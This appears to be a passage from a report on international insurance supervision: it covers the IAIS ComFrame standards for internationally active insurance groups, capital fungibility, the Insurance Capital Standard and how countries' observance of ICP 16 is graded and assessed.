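In limited circumstances, the group-wide supervisor may exempt a group that meets the criteria or designate one that doesn't. It may exempt a group that is about to sell much of its insurance business, or one whose foreign premiums exceed 10% in total but are negligible in each country. It may designate a group because, for instance, a merger will soon take it over the threshold, or another supervisor requests it because the group is very important in that supervisor's market. The guidance also mentions groups that restructure to avoid the criteria, such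 as by splitting into several smaller groups. The supervisor should base any exception on documented, verifiable information. This discretion makes the threshold harder to evade, but two supervisors could treat similar groups differently.

IAIS's *Register of IAIGs* (2026) lists 61 groups from 19 jurisdictions as of 14 October 2026. The United States has thirteen, France and Japan have seven each, and the United Kingdom has five. Nine jurisdictions have only one. The American groups include AIG, MetLife and Berkshire Hathaway. Because states supervise insurance in the United States, nine state authorities supervise the thirteen groups. The register includes only groups that their supervisors have publicly disclosed.

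Most of the more than 200 jurisdictions with members in the IAIS therefore have no IAIG of their own to supervise. Many still have local subsidiaries of these groups, and they depend on a supervisor in another country for a view of the whole group.

### What ComFrame adds to Principle 16

Principle 16 contains 24 ComFrame standards. Like the ordinary standards, they bind a group only if its supervisor imposes them. The table shows the main additions.

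| Subject | Duty for insurers in general | Added duty for IAIGs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Identify material risks and how they interact (16.1) | Keep the framework as consistent as possible across the group (CF 16.1.a) |
| Dealings within the group | Guidance only (16.1.8 and 16.1.9) | Track important transactions, their risks and the restrictions on them (CF 16.1.c) |
| Measurement | Use a sufficiently wide range of techniques (16.2) | Use an economic capital model (CF 16.2.a) and run stress and reverse stress tests (CF 16.2.b) |
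| Independent review | Guidance only, for the ORSA, where appropriate (16.11.2) | Review of the whole risk framework at least once every three years (CF 16.2.c) |
| Liquidity | Basic processes for all (16.8); stress tests, liquid assets, a funding plan and a report as necessary (16.9) | All four in every case, with a report at least once a year (CF 16.9.a to 16.9.d) |
| ORSA | Regular, with certain stress tests as necessary (16.10 and 16.12) | Group-wide, with those tests in every case (CF 16.12.a and 16.12.b) |
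| Recovery | Evaluate options in advance; a plan for some insurers (16.15) | A recovery plan for every IAIG (CF 16.15.a) |

Many of these duties already appear in the ordinary standards and guidance. The main change is that ComFrame requires every IAIG to take measures that other insurers need take only "as necessary", such as macroeconomic stress tests. It also turns reverse stress testing and independent review from guidance into standards.

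The framework has to be consistent so that head office can combine the companies' results. If the northern company prepares for the worst storm in 200 years and the coastal company for the worst in 50, head office cannot simply add their results and get a meaningful total. CF 16.1.a still allows differences, because national laws may require different methods. The group has to make material differences transparent and link them explicitly to legal requirements and to the risks of the business in each country.

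Under CF 16.1.c, the group has to track transactions between its members that are of substantial importance to it. These may be loans, guarantees, dividends, reinsurance or contracts for shared services. The guarantee in the opening example would be one of them. According to the guidance, one part of a group may withdraw its support from another because of bad publicity, poor results or a supervisor's order. A subsidiary should therefore not assume that its parent will keep helping it, even if the parent has always done so before.

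CF 16.2.a requires an IAIG to use an economic capital model, which estimates how much capital the group would need in reasonably foreseeable bad conditions. Other insurers may choose whether to use one. An IAIG's model must take account of the different sectors, countries and economic environments in which the group works. The standard applies only to quantifiable risks. A damaged reputation or a political dispute may not fit into the model, and the guidance singles out both for consideration in the group-wide ORSA.

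The independent review under CF 16.2.c partly fills the gap in the ordinary standards, where the supervisor's own review may be the only outside check. But the guidance allows an internal body to do it, provided that the reviewer is independent and had no responsibility for, or active part in, whatever it reviews. The standard requires a review at least every three years, which is a long time for a group that buys and sells companies. The guidance suggests that a major change, for instance in strategy or structure, may call for an extra review, but the standard does not require one.

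The annual liquidity report covers the group's appetite for liquidity risk, its limits, its current position relative to both, its strategies and processes, its vulnerabilities and ways of improving its position, and the results of its stress tests. The group also has to hold enough assets that it can sell quickly "in appropriate locations". Government bonds held in one country may be of little use to a subsidiary in another that has to pay claims quickly.

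Other standards require the group to have common policies on investments, claims and actuarial work, and a strategy for reinsurance. Its actuaries must report to the board every year on matters including the group's future financial condition and whether it has set aside enough for claims. They must also consider members of the group that are unregulated or are not insurers.

Finally, every IAIG must have a recovery plan and information systems that can quickly produce the data needed for it. The guidance recommends writing down in advance the events that would trigger the plan, such as a likely breach of the capital requirement. It suggests measures such as selling subsidiaries, suspending dividends and withholding bonuses, and recommends estimating how long each would take. For example, a group that planned to sell a subsidiary in two weeks would find out before a crisis if the local authorities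 usually need six months to approve a sale.

ComFrame does not require an IAIG to publish its ORSA. Standard CF 16.4.a covers external communication of the group's risk appetite, but the guidance allows the public version to be less detailed than the internal one.

### Capital that cannot move

A single insurer can usually use all its capital to pay any claim, but a group often cannot, because its capital belongs to separate companies in separate countries. The IAIS calls capital fungible if the group can use it wherever it is needed. CF 16.12.a requires the group-wide ORSA to take account of how fungible the capital is and whether assets can be transferred.

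The same invented group, now without the loan and the guarantee, shows why. Its three companies have combined capital of €900 million, against local requirements totalling €600 million. A hurricane then costs the coastal company €200 million. All figures are in millions of euros, and the requirements stay the same throughout.

| Company | Requirement | Capital before the storm | Capital after the storm | After help from the home company |
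|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 200 | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| Northern | 300 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Coastal | 100 | 150 | -50 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 700 | 700 |

After the storm, the group as a whole still has €700 million, or 117% of the combined requirement. But the coastal company now owes €50 million more than it owns and needs €150 million to meet its requirement again, which someone who sees only the group total would miss.

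The home company can spare €50 million and still meet its own capital requirement. The northern company has €200 million to spare, more than enough to cover the rest. But its supervisor refuses to let the money leave the country, because the storm season is not over and the supervisor's duty is to policyholders in the north. With only the home company's help, the coastal company ends up with no capital.

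The northern company's €200 million protects northern policyholders, and the group would be mistaken to count it as protection for coastal policyholders as well. In a proper group-wide ORSA, the group would have tested the effects of the storm on the assumption that this money could not leave the northern company. The group might then have given the coastal company more capital in advance, bought it more reinsurance, or had the northern company pay larger dividends in quiet years, when its supervisor had less reason to object.

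Supervisors are most likely to block transfers in a crisis, when groups most want to make them, and even a supervisor willing to allow a transfer may act too slowly. The IAIS mentions the time it takes to move resources between companies and the effects of exchange rates in its guidance. It also recommends that a group be able to show how much of the benefit of spreading its risks would remain under stress.

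Guidance 16.12.4 also warns against counting capital twice. If a parent puts €100 million into a subsidiary, the parent owns shares worth €100 million and the subsidiary has €100 million of capital. Adding the two gives €200 million, but only €100 million is available to pay claims.

### The Insurance Capital Standard and the American method

The standards described so far specify the kinds of assessment supervisors should require. The Insurance Capital Standard (ICS), which the IAIS adopted in December 2024, is the quantitative part of ComFrame and sets a prescribed capital requirement for the whole IAIG.

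The ICS takes a consolidated approach, applying a single standardised calculation to the group roughly as if it were one company. The United States wanted to use the Aggregation Method instead, which Sullivan & Cromwell's *IAIS Adopts Global Frameworks for Insurance Supervision* describes. This method takes the capital requirements that already apply to each company under local rules, scales them to a common basis and adds them up.

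Scaling is necessary because local rules differ in strictness. Suppose one country requires €50 million of capital for a set of policies and another requires €100 million for the same set. Adding the local figures would make a group with most of its business in the first country look safer than it is. A scaling factor of two would correct this difference, but a single factor for a whole country cannot correct every difference. If the first country's rules are lenient on interest rate risk and strict on storms, a group that sells mainly pensions could still have too low a requirement.

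The consolidated approach has its own weakness, because it can count a saving that the group may not be able to use. In the earlier example, two unrelated risks that each needed €100 million needed only about €141 million together. A calculation for the whole group can recognise that saving, while one that adds up separate companies may not. But if the two risks belong to companies in different countries, the saving depends on capital being able to move between them, and after the storm it could not. The IAIS acknowledges a similar trade-off in its guidance on how groups should measure their own risks, where consolidation allows credit for diversification but other methods may show individual risks in more detail.

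The dispute was also commercial, because if the American method were more lenient, American groups could hold less capital than foreign competitors of the same size. In 2022 the IAIS consulted on the criteria it would use to compare the two methods. Insurance Europe's *Response to IAIS consultation on draft criteria to assess comparability* (2022) stressed that the capital standard was particularly relevant to European insurers because so many IAIGs are European. Sixteen of the IAIGs on the current register are from the European Union.

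In late 2024, the IAIS concluded that the Aggregation Method provides a basis for implementing the ICS with comparable outcomes, but its assessment also raised issues for the United States to address. The decision let the United States keep a system built on state rules for individual companies, and it left open whether the final version would deliver what the IAIS expected.

American supervisors are still working on those issues. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state supervisors coordinate, created a working group in early 2025 to implement the ICS through the Aggregation Method. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 the group discussed a draft outline of its review of American group regulation, including recommendations on the issues the IAIS had raised. About a fifth of all IAIGs are American,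 so the comparability of the whole system depends a good deal on the outcome.

### Implementation in 2026

In Moonstone's *Global Insurance Capital Standard gets the nod*, Shigeru Ariizumi, then chair of the IAIS's Executive Committee, said of the ICS, "Setting a standard is one thing, implementation is another." Some countries are still putting ComFrame's risk management standards into law, even though they are five years older than the ICS.

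Bermuda is one of them. The Bermuda Monetary Authority supervises four of the groups on the register. In August 2026 it published draft rules to implement ComFrame, as Bernews' *Consultation On Proposed Insurance Rules* (2026) reported. The consultation closed on 30 September, and the final rules were due in the last quarter of the year.

The draft closely follows the ComFrame standards in Principle 16. Mondaq's *Proposed Supervision Rules For Internationally Active Insurance Groups* (2026) lists economic capital models, an independent review of the risk framework at least every three years, and group-wide strategies for reinsurance and claims. Appleby's *Supervision Rules For Internationally Active Insurance Groups Being Proposed By BMA* (2026) adds monitoring of significant transactions within the group and an independent review of internal controls at least once a year. The rules would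 make duties that supervisors agreed on in 2019 binding on particular companies in Bermuda seven years later.

The gap in actual supervision may have been smaller. The authority considers the new expectations broadly consistent with how it already supervises IAIGs. Groups will still have specific new obligations and will need to improve their documentation, reporting and internal processes.

Checks on how countries implement ComFrame are at an earlier stage. The IAIS plans to assess implementation of the ICS in two steps. In the first, which it planned for 2026, members assess their own progress, as Miyoshi (2026), co-chair of the IAIS, confirmed in *Supervisory cooperation in a fragmented world*. The results will provide a baseline for measuring later progress. For the second step, the IAIS aims to begin a detailed assessment of individual jurisdictions by 2027, according to Insurance Business'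 *Insurance association adopts global Insurance Capital Standard*. In September 2025, the IAIS was still consulting on the basics of the method and used its newsletter to invite interested parties to an online event on the high-level principles (IAIS, 2025).

The first step therefore depends on what supervisors report about themselves. A supervisor that has written rules but rarely enforces them may rate itself higher than an outsider would. The self-assessment can show which countries admit to being behind, but is weaker evidence that the others have finished.

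The IAIS has more experience assessing a related set of standards, the Holistic Framework, which deals with systemic risk, the danger that trouble among insurers will spread to the financial system and the wider economy. It assessed ten large insurance markets in 2022 and six more in 2025. *IAIS Publishes Report on Second Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (Chaplin, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the six as Australia, Bermuda, Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, which together supervise ten IAIGs (IAIS, 2026). When it completed this work in March 2026, the IAIS (2026) called it a strong foundation for "future assessments" of ComFrame and the ICS. The IMF has already included ComFrame in at least one assessment, that of France. But there is still little outside evidence of how fully most of the 19 jurisdictions apply the extra standards.

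### Objections from the industry

When the IAIS consulted on ComFrame in 2018, insurers complained that the draft was too detailed. They also argued that it would put the groups it covered at a competitive disadvantage and add an unnecessary layer to existing supervision.

The IAIS left itself and the groups some room on the level of detail in the adopted text. ComFrame "does not create a one-size-fits all approach" and favours neither centralised nor decentralised groups. A supervisor may also accept existing documents, such as the ORSA report, in place of a separate liquidity report. Still, the standard lists six things a liquidity report must contain, which is fairly detailed for an international agreement.

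The complaint came up again in February 2026, when the IAIS was consulting on how groups should report and disclose their ICS figures. The GFIA (2026), the global federation of insurers' associations, welcomed the ICS but found "the level of detail and prescriptiveness" far greater than was suitable for the core principles. It pointed out that most jurisdictions will implement the ICS through their existing local frameworks. The objection is reasonable if the aim is for each supervisor to reach the same outcome in its own way. But ComFrame is also supposed to make supervision comparable, and outsiders will struggle to compare capital figures that every country reports differently.

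The IAIS has changed at least the form of ComFrame's extra layer. The 2013 draft was a separate 108-page document divided into modules. The additional standards now sit beside the ordinary ones they build on, so supervisors can more easily see what is new, though this does not reduce what a group has to do. Bermuda's experience supports part of the objection. If the authority there was already doing most of this before it wrote the rules, the additional cost for groups will probably come more from paperwork than from new ways of managing risk.

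The competitive handicap depends on whom a group competes with. A subsidiary of an IAIG may sell home insurance in the same towns as a large domestic insurer whose group needs no economic capital model and no three-yearly review. The domestic insurer avoids those costs, although the principles allow its supervisor to impose similar duties. It also cannot fail as the invented group did, with its money stuck in another country. Uneven implementation creates a different handicap, because an IAIG whose home supervisor applies ComFrame in full bears costs that a rival IAIG avoids if its own supervisor delays.

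## How a country's observance is graded

The IAIS has a methodology for comparing countries by grading their observance, which is the degree to which a country's law and supervisory practice meet a standard. The grade applies to the country, not its insurers. A country can earn a good grade even if one of its insurers is badly run, as long as the supervisor has required the right things and steps in when it finds a problem.

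### The five grades

Assessors first grade each standard separately. The IAIS defines five grades:

- Observed: the supervisor has the legal authority and the practices to carry out the standard effectively, and uses them when required.
- Largely Observed: there are only minor shortcomings, which raise no concern about the supervisor's ability and intent to reach full observance within a set period.
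- Partly Observed: the shortcomings are enough to raise doubts about the supervisor's ability to achieve observance.
- Not Observed: there is no substantive progress towards observance.
- Not Applicable: the standard does not fit the country's structural, legal and institutional features.

An assessor choosing between Largely Observed and Partly Observed has to judge how likely the supervisor is to close the gap in its observance, as well as how large the gap is. Suppose two supervisors review the ORSAs of large insurers thoroughly but have not yet reviewed those of small insurers. One has just hired staff for the job, and the other has lost half its budget. The first might get Largely Observed and the second Partly Observed, even though the gap today is the same.

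Assessors should judge only the laws and practices already in place. They mention pending reforms in a comment but give no credit for them, so Bermuda's draft rules for IAIGs would not count towards its grade until they take effect. This is a little awkward to combine with the instruction to judge a supervisor's intent, because an assessor judging intent will naturally look at the supervisor's plans.

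The grade for the whole principle depends on the grades for its standards. A principle is Observed only if every applicable standard is Observed, so a country with fifteen standards Observed and one Largely Observed can get at most Largely Observed for Principle 16. The IAIS concedes that assessment is "not an exact science" and gives no formula for the lower grades. For example, it does not specify how many weak standards turn a Largely Observed principle into a Partly Observed one.

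The rule makes Observed harder to get on principles with more standards. If a country had a 90% chance of Observed on each standard, and the chances were independent, it would get Observed about 66% of the time on a principle with four standards, such as ICP 1 on the supervisor's objectives and powers, but only about 19% of the time on one with sixteen. The true difference is probably smaller, because an understaffed supervisor will tend to miss several standards at once. But the IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) also says that the length of Principle 16 makes full compliance more challenging.

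In countries with an IAIG, assessors also need to decide in advance whether the ComFrame standards count towards the grade for the principle or are graded separately. The choice could matter a good deal for Principle 16, because ComFrame adds 24 standards to the principle's own 16. If a country hosts only subsidiaries of IAIGs, assessors do not grade it on ComFrame standards addressed solely to the group-wide supervisor.

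### Law, practice and guidance

A country cannot be rated Observed on most standards just by passing a law. The supervisor must also have the practices and resources to apply the law, and assessors should consider whether the supervisor enforces compliance. Suppose a country's law requires every insurer to submit an ORSA each March, but the supervisor has three staff for eighty insurers, and the staff file the reports without reading them. The law matches Standard 16.10, but the supervisor doesn't know whether insurers are doing a real assessment each year or resubmitting the old one. The country also fails Standard 16.16, which covers the supervisor's review.

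The IAIS makes an exception for standards that concern legislation itself, such as the requirement in ICP 1 that primary legislation define which authority supervises insurers. A supervisor without explicit legal authority for a practice can still be graded Observed if it clearly substantiates the practice and stakeholders generally accept it. This suits countries where supervisors work more through letters and meetings than through rules, though a supervisor without legal authority has less to rely on if an insurer refuses to cooperate.

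Assessors do not grade guidance. Marking a country down for ignoring a "should" would turn a recommendation into an obligation that the members never agreed to, and would penalise countries that reach the same outcome by another route. An assessor may still use guidance to work out what a broad standard means. In the peer review of Principle 16, the IAIS asked optional questions about climate and cyber risk, but the grades came only from the 55 questions on the standards.

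Supervision depends on things outside the supervisor's control, such as reliable courts, trained actuaries and independent auditors. The IAIS calls these preconditions. Assessors may describe them and identify the principles they affect, but should not grade them. A supervisor can therefore get a fairly good grade even where weak courts would make its orders hard to enforce, and a reader would learn of the problem only from the description.

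### Who supplies the evidence and who grades it

Grades on the same scale can differ greatly in reliability, depending on who did the assessment and what they examined. The table compares the five main kinds of assessment.

| Assessment | Who supplies the evidence | Who grades | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The supervisor | The supervisor, sometimes with outside help | Whatever the country chooses |
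| IAIS peer review | The supervisor, through a questionnaire | Experts from other supervisors, from the desk | Overall and regional results, without country grades |
| IAIS member assessment | The supervisor, in more depth | Assessors working for the IAIS | Whatever the country chooses |
| IAIS targeted assessment | Supervisors of selected large markets | Assessors working for the IAIS | An IAIS report on the findings |
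| Detailed assessment in an FSAP | The supervisor, and others whom the assessors interview | Assessors working for the IMF and the World Bank | Whatever the country agrees to |

IAIS members commit under its by-laws to "undergo periodic self-assessments and peer reviews". A supervisor can use the IAIS self-assessment tool at any time. It knows its own gaps better than an outside assessor would, but it is as tempted to rate itself too favourably as an insurer writing its ORSA.

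In the peer review, experts assign the grades instead of the supervisor being assessed. For the review of Principle 16, the IAIS invited all its members to answer an online questionnaire, and 67 authorities (42% of members) took part. The IAIS scored the answers against quantitative criteria, then seven experts from six countries reviewed them and assigned the grades. Each authority could comment on a draft of its individual report. The experts received 292 comments and accepted corrections that came with enough supporting information.

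The experts still relied on what supervisors wrote about themselves. If a supervisor seldom followed a practice it described, there were no visits or interviews with insurers that could reveal this. The experts' own authorities were also among the 67. More than half of the members did not take part, so the results may well make the membership as a whole look better than it is, if authorities with weak systems were less keen to answer.

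The public report on the review gives results by region and type of country. Only IAIS members can see the annex with each jurisdiction's result, so a policyholder cannot use the report to look up their own country's grade. The individual reports contain no recommendations for the country. The IAIS makes those only in its two more intensive programmes.

The Member Assessment Programme comprehensively reviews how a single member implements the standards. The targeted assessments cover only the standards of the Holistic Framework on systemic risk, some of which are in Principle 16. The sixteen markets chosen for them make up around two-thirds of the Financial Stability Board's membership, according to Insurancebiz's *IAIS welcomes release of the FSB's first list of insurers* (2024). The IAIS regards the peer review and the targeted assessments as supplementing each other and cautions that neither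 can replace the other.

When the IAIS assesses how countries implement the Insurance Capital Standard, it will also review how the United States has dealt with the open issues in the Aggregation Method, according to Linklaters' *IAIS adopts Insurance Capital Standard and updates existing qualitative standards*.

### An FSAP from start to finish

Assessors in the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) work for organisations outside the IAIS. The IMF and the World Bank have used international supervisory standards in the programme since 2000. The IMF examines advanced economies on its own and usually examines developing and emerging economies with the World Bank.

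The IMF's part of the FSAP, an assessment of financial stability, is mandatory for some countries and voluntary for others. When the IMF reviewed the programme in 2021, it raised the number of mandatory jurisdictions from 29 to 47, chosen for the size of their financial sectors and their links with other financial sectors. It decided to assess 32 of them every five years and the other 15 every ten years.

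Even a mandatory FSAP need not include grades for insurance supervision. Das, Jenkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Supervisory Standards in the Financial Sector Assessment Program*, explain that graded assessments are voluntary for every IMF member. IMF staff and the national authorities therefore begin by negotiating the scope. They can agree on a detailed assessment, in which assessors grade the country against all the ICPs, or a focused review, which covers selected principles without grades, or they can largely leave out insurance supervision.

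Their choice depends on how important and how vulnerable the insurance sector is, and on how much the sector, its supervision and the standards have changed since the last grades. The authorities supply an up-to-date self-assessment to inform it. In a detailed assessment, the assessors also start from this document, along with the country's laws, the supervisor's internal guidelines and, if the supervisor agrees, confidential material. The IAIS recommends that assessors analyse as much of this as possible before they travel.

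Unlike a desk review, the mission lets the assessors visit the country and check the written account against what others tell them. Besides the supervisor, they may need to meet ministries, insurers, consumer groups, actuaries and auditors. If a supervisor says it challenges weak ORSAs, the assessors can ask for examples and then ask an insurer's risk manager what happened after the company submitted its last ORSA.

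The assessors then write a Detailed Assessment Report with a grade for each principle. According to the IAIS, such a report should contain prioritised recommendations and any formal comments from the supervisor, and should note any information the assessors requested but did not receive. The supervisor can use its comments to record disagreement with a grade but cannot veto it. The main findings of the FSAP go into a separate report on the stability of the whole financial system, which IMF staff present to the IMF's Executive Board.

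The IAIS encourages countries to publish the results but leaves the decision to them. Under the IMF's transparency policy, the published version may omit market-sensitive information. The Financial Stability Board publishes the date of each member's latest graded assessment, so outsiders can at least see how old it is. The IMF can follow up on the recommendations in its regular economic consultations with the country, and the next FSAP can examine how the country responded to them.

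In 2014, IMF staff proposed that assessors focus on fewer principles, those most relevant to the stability of the financial system. Several of the IMF's directors worried that this would leave gaps, and the bodies that write the standards for banking, insurance and securities objected to grading only a subset. These bodies argued that the principles are interrelated and equally important, and that a full assessment gives a country a strong incentive to improve. They also said that supervisors rely on full assessments to judge the quality of supervision in other countries where their own firms operate.

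In the compromise that Das and colleagues describe, assessors assign grades only when they assess a standard in full. A focused review starts from an agreed list of "base principles", to which the standard-setting bodies added corporate governance, reinsurance and group-wide supervision in the case of insurance. (The IMF had permitted partial graded assessments since 2010, but countries rarely met the conditions.)

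This protects the meaning of a grade, but countries may go a long time between grades. IMF staff and the standard-setting bodies did not agree on a fixed interval, because that would conflict with the voluntary nature of the assessments. A country may therefore undergo an FSAP every five years without getting a new grade for Principle 16. A grade from 2018, for instance, does not cover the recovery planning requirements that the IAIS added in November 2019.

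### Grading a duty that leaves room for judgement

Proportionality complicates each of these assessments. An assessor cannot treat a small funeral insurer's ten-page ORSA as a shortcoming just because a global group writes 200 pages. But a supervisor can also cite proportionality to excuse its neglect of small insurers.

The words "as necessary" give the supervisor even more discretion than proportionality does, because they let it decide whether an insurer must do something at all. Proportionality mostly affects how much the insurer must do. The phrase appears in Standards 16.2 (macroeconomic stress tests), 16.6 (counterparty risk), 16.9 (liquidity) and 16.12 (stress tests in the ORSA). Until December 2024, it also appeared in 16.15 (recovery).

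Suppose two supervisors each oversee forty similar insurers. One examines how quickly each insurer's customers could withdraw their money, then requires liquidity stress tests from ten of the forty. The other requires none and explains that none were necessary. If the assessor accepts that explanation, a supervisor that prefers not to act can meet Standard 16.9 without doing anything. If the assessor decides which insurers needed the tests, someone who has spent a few weeks in the country overrules an authority that has known the companies for years. The assessor could instead grade how each supervisor reached its decision. The second supervisor would then do badly unless it could produce an analysis of its forty insurers.

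From the targeted assessments, the IAIS concluded that Standards 16.9 and 16.15, especially the phrase "as necessary", needed to be interpreted more consistently. In the peer review, some jurisdictions said they explicitly applied the detailed liquidity requirements, while others addressed them only to particular companies such as IAIGs. Some had formal processes for deciding which insurers the recovery requirements covered, while others relied on the supervisor's judgement.

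One authority in the Middle East and North Africa required detailed liquidity processes from an insurer that was insolvent or whose balance sheet had changed materially. It monitored liquidity ratios every quarter as an early warning, but an insurer that is already insolvent is late to start planning how to find cash. A supervisor in Western Europe applied stricter liquidity requirements to insurers covered by group recovery plans, which would normally bring a company under them much earlier. Both supervisors could say that they applied 16.9 as necessary.

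### What the IAIS changed in December 2024

The IAIS responded to complaints that the standards were unclear and that they were too prescriptive by loosening some wording and tightening other wording. A comparison of the 2019 text with the IAIS's *Draft revisions to supervisory material related to the Holistic Framework* (2024) and the adopted version shows both kinds of change.

| Standard | Before | After |
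|---|---|---|
| 16.6, counterparty risk | The investment policy includes a counterparty risk appetite statement, as necessary | The policy specifies the insurer's counterparty risk appetite, as necessary |
| 16.9, liquidity | Four detailed measures, as necessary | The same four measures, as necessary, with new guidance on the form of the contingency funding plan |
| 16.15, recovery | Insurers evaluate their risks and recovery options, as necessary | Insurers evaluate them in advance; the supervisor has a process and criteria for deciding who needs a recovery plan, with a minimum group that must have one |

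The change to 16.6 affects what an assessor looks for, because an insurer that covers this appetite in its investment policy no longer needs a separate statement.

The IAIS's changes on liquidity were only to the guidance. The contingency funding plan, which covers how to raise emergency cash, may now be a separate document or, if the supervisor agrees, part of another one. During the consultation, the American state supervisors' association pointed out that the draft only described the plan as documented. The IAIS accepted its suggestion to write that the plan "should be documented".

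Recovery planning changed the most. The March 2024 draft contained a separate standard on recovery plans, which would have brought Principle 16 to seventeen standards. After the consultation, the IAIS merged it into Standard 16.15 and added the guidance on using the ORSA for the evaluation. It also wanted the standard to match the Financial Stability Board's rules on failing financial institutions.

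Under the new wording, an assessor can also check whether the supervisor has established criteria for deciding which insurers need a plan, and whether the insurers it considers systemically important or critical have one. The draft listed factors for the criteria, including size, complexity, links with other firms and how easily others could replace the insurer's services. The supervisor still has to judge which insurers are critical, but if it requires no plans at all, it now has to show how it reached that result.

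The IAIS used a similar approach in ICP 12, which covers insurers that leave the market or fail. It split a single ComFrame standard on the supervisor's powers over a failing group into several, to allow "a more precise implementation assessment". When one grade covered a long list of powers, a reader could not tell whether a country lacked a minor power or the ability to take control of the group. However, Standards 16.2, 16.6, 16.9 and 16.12 still contain the phrase "as necessary", so the assessor still has difficulty with it.

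### The case for discretion and the case for firmer wording

Insurers have long argued for discretion. In the IAIS's *Public consultation comments received on the November 2018 Holistic Framework document* (2019), an association of insurers in Bermuda wrote that liquidity measures should be proportional and relevant to the individual insurer, rather than rigid as in banking. A single liquidity rule for banks and insurers would indeed fit insurers badly, because depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while a homeowner can claim on fire insurance only after a fire.

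In its response to the *IAIS Draft Revisions to Supervisory Material Related to the Holistic Framework* (2024), the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of financial firms, called the draft "unduly prescriptive". It favoured planning over formal plans because the right way to rescue an insurer depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. It also opposed choosing insurers by size or market share and wanted supervisors to consider whether a company's activities could endanger the financial system. The IIF thought each company should decide, in consultation with its supervisor, whether to adopt a formal recovery plan.

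The argument about circumstances is a good argument against detailed instructions on how to recover. In line with it, ComFrame's guidance lets an IAIG take measures that are not in its plan. The argument is weaker as a reason to let the company decide whether to have a plan, because an insurer that has underestimated its risks is also likely to underestimate its need for one. If companies made that decision, an assessor would have little to grade, because the absence of plans could mean either that the insurers were sound or that nobody had checked whether they were.

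The IAIS replied in its *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft revisions to supervisory material* (2024) that the text struck "a fair balance" between international standards and local circumstances. It answered the argument about activities by saying that in a crisis "it is an insurer that fails, not only an activity".

Others wanted wording at least as firm. Singapore's supervisor supported a parallel change in ICP 12 that requires plans for handling the failure of systemically important or critical insurers. In the same consultation, the international association of actuaries (IAA, 2024) asked why one guidance paragraph in ICP 12 used "may" in its first sentence and "should" in its last, and preferred "should" in both. Firmer wording makes it easier for a supervisor to insist on something, and for assessors in different countries to reach the same grade on the same facts.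 But it may also lead supervisors to concentrate on producing the documents that assessors will ask for. Japan's general insurers raised a related concern about ICP 12, warning against burdens that are "not substantively meaningful".

The APCIA, an American insurers' association, was fairly content with the draft because it suggested factors for a jurisdiction to consider without mandating any particular criterion. The United States could therefore take account of its state guaranty funds, which help policyholders when an insurer fails. But this freedom also limits what the revision can achieve, because two supervisors can each establish criteria, apply them faithfully, and still disagree about whether the same kind of insurer needs a plan.

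## What the assessments have found

In the IAIS peer review of October 2024, experts graded 67 authorities on Principle 16: five were Observed, 42 Largely Observed, 19 Partly Observed and one Not Observed. The IAIS considered the 70% share in the top two grades high, but acknowledged that full observance is a challenge.

The experts applied the November 2019 text. Authorities received the questionnaire in October 2023, more than a year before the latest revision, so the grades do not cover the newer wording. They do not cover ComFrame either, so a country could do well in this review even if it had none of the extra rules for IAIGs.

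### Results by region

| Region | Share of members taking part | Observed | Largely Observed | Partly Observed | Not Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 100% | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe | 62% | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America | 55% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Central and Eastern Europe, Transcaucasia | 48% | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia and Oceania | 46% | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 45% | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
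| Offshore and Caribbean | 32% | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25% | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All regions | 42% | 5 | 42 | 19 | 1 |

No authority in Western Europe or North America was rated below Largely Observed. Most of those in Western Europe work under Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' capital, risk management and reporting, which has applied since 2016 and requires an ORSA. That probably explains much of the similarity in their ratings. Five of six authorities in Latin America were rated only Partly Observed, as were four of five in the Middle East and North Africa. These groups are so small that one different rating would change the regional percentage by 17 or 20 points.

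The results also differ by type of country. Of the 20 authorities from jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board, 17 got one of the top two grades. So did 11 of the 13 from other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only 19 of the remaining 34.

Participation was lowest in some of the regions where supervisors tend to have the fewest resources. In sub-Saharan Africa, three-quarters of the members did not answer. The 100% rate for North America overstates participation, because the IAIS counted the United States as a single member when calculating the rate. Only four of the 56 American states and territories that are members took part: Connecticut, Illinois, Nebraska and New York.

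Authorities with weak rules may have been less willing to participate, but that can't explain every absence. Japan, which has seven IAIGs, is not on the list of participants, and neither are India and mainland China.

### The weakest standards

Authorities did best on the basic policies. On basic liquidity management (Standard 16.8), 93% were rated Observed or Largely Observed, as were 90% on underwriting policy (Standard 16.7). Only 28% were rated Observed on the more detailed liquidity measures in Standard 16.9, so most authorities still have work to do on those.

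Grades were lowest on Standard 16.15, which covers recovery from severe stress. On this standard, 21% of authorities were graded Observed, 36% Largely Observed and 30%, or about 20 authorities, Not Observed. The IAIS points out that the requirements on liquidity and recovery dated only from 2019 and that countries were still implementing them. New EU law will require recovery plans from insurers that meet certain criteria, and some European countries introduced such plans early.

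Some shortfalls were in the authorities' rules. Several authorities did not require insurers to quantify their risks and the links between them, although Standard 16.2 requires it. Others lacked a clear legal power to review an insurer's risk framework and order improvements, which they need to meet Standard 16.16.

Other shortfalls were in supervisory practice. Most authorities said they did not regularly assess insurers' policies on asset-liability management, the subject of Standard 16.5. They looked at these policies during on-site inspections or when they were already worried about an insurer. So the supervisor of a life insurer with thirty-year obligations may not read its asset-liability management policy until after interest rates have fallen.

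The questionnaire also had three optional questions on whether a country's rules require insurers to address particular risks. Of the 50 authorities that answered on cyber risk, 42% had rules that addressed it fully and explicitly, and 26% had rules that did not address it. The figures for climate risk were similar, at 37% and 27%. Group risk was addressed more often, with 63% addressing it fully and 15% not at all. A likely reason is that Standard 16.12 names group risk but neither of the others. The general duty to address foreseeable material risks should include all three when they matter to an insurer, but rules seem to be patchier for risks that the standard doesn't name.

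### Countries without an ORSA duty

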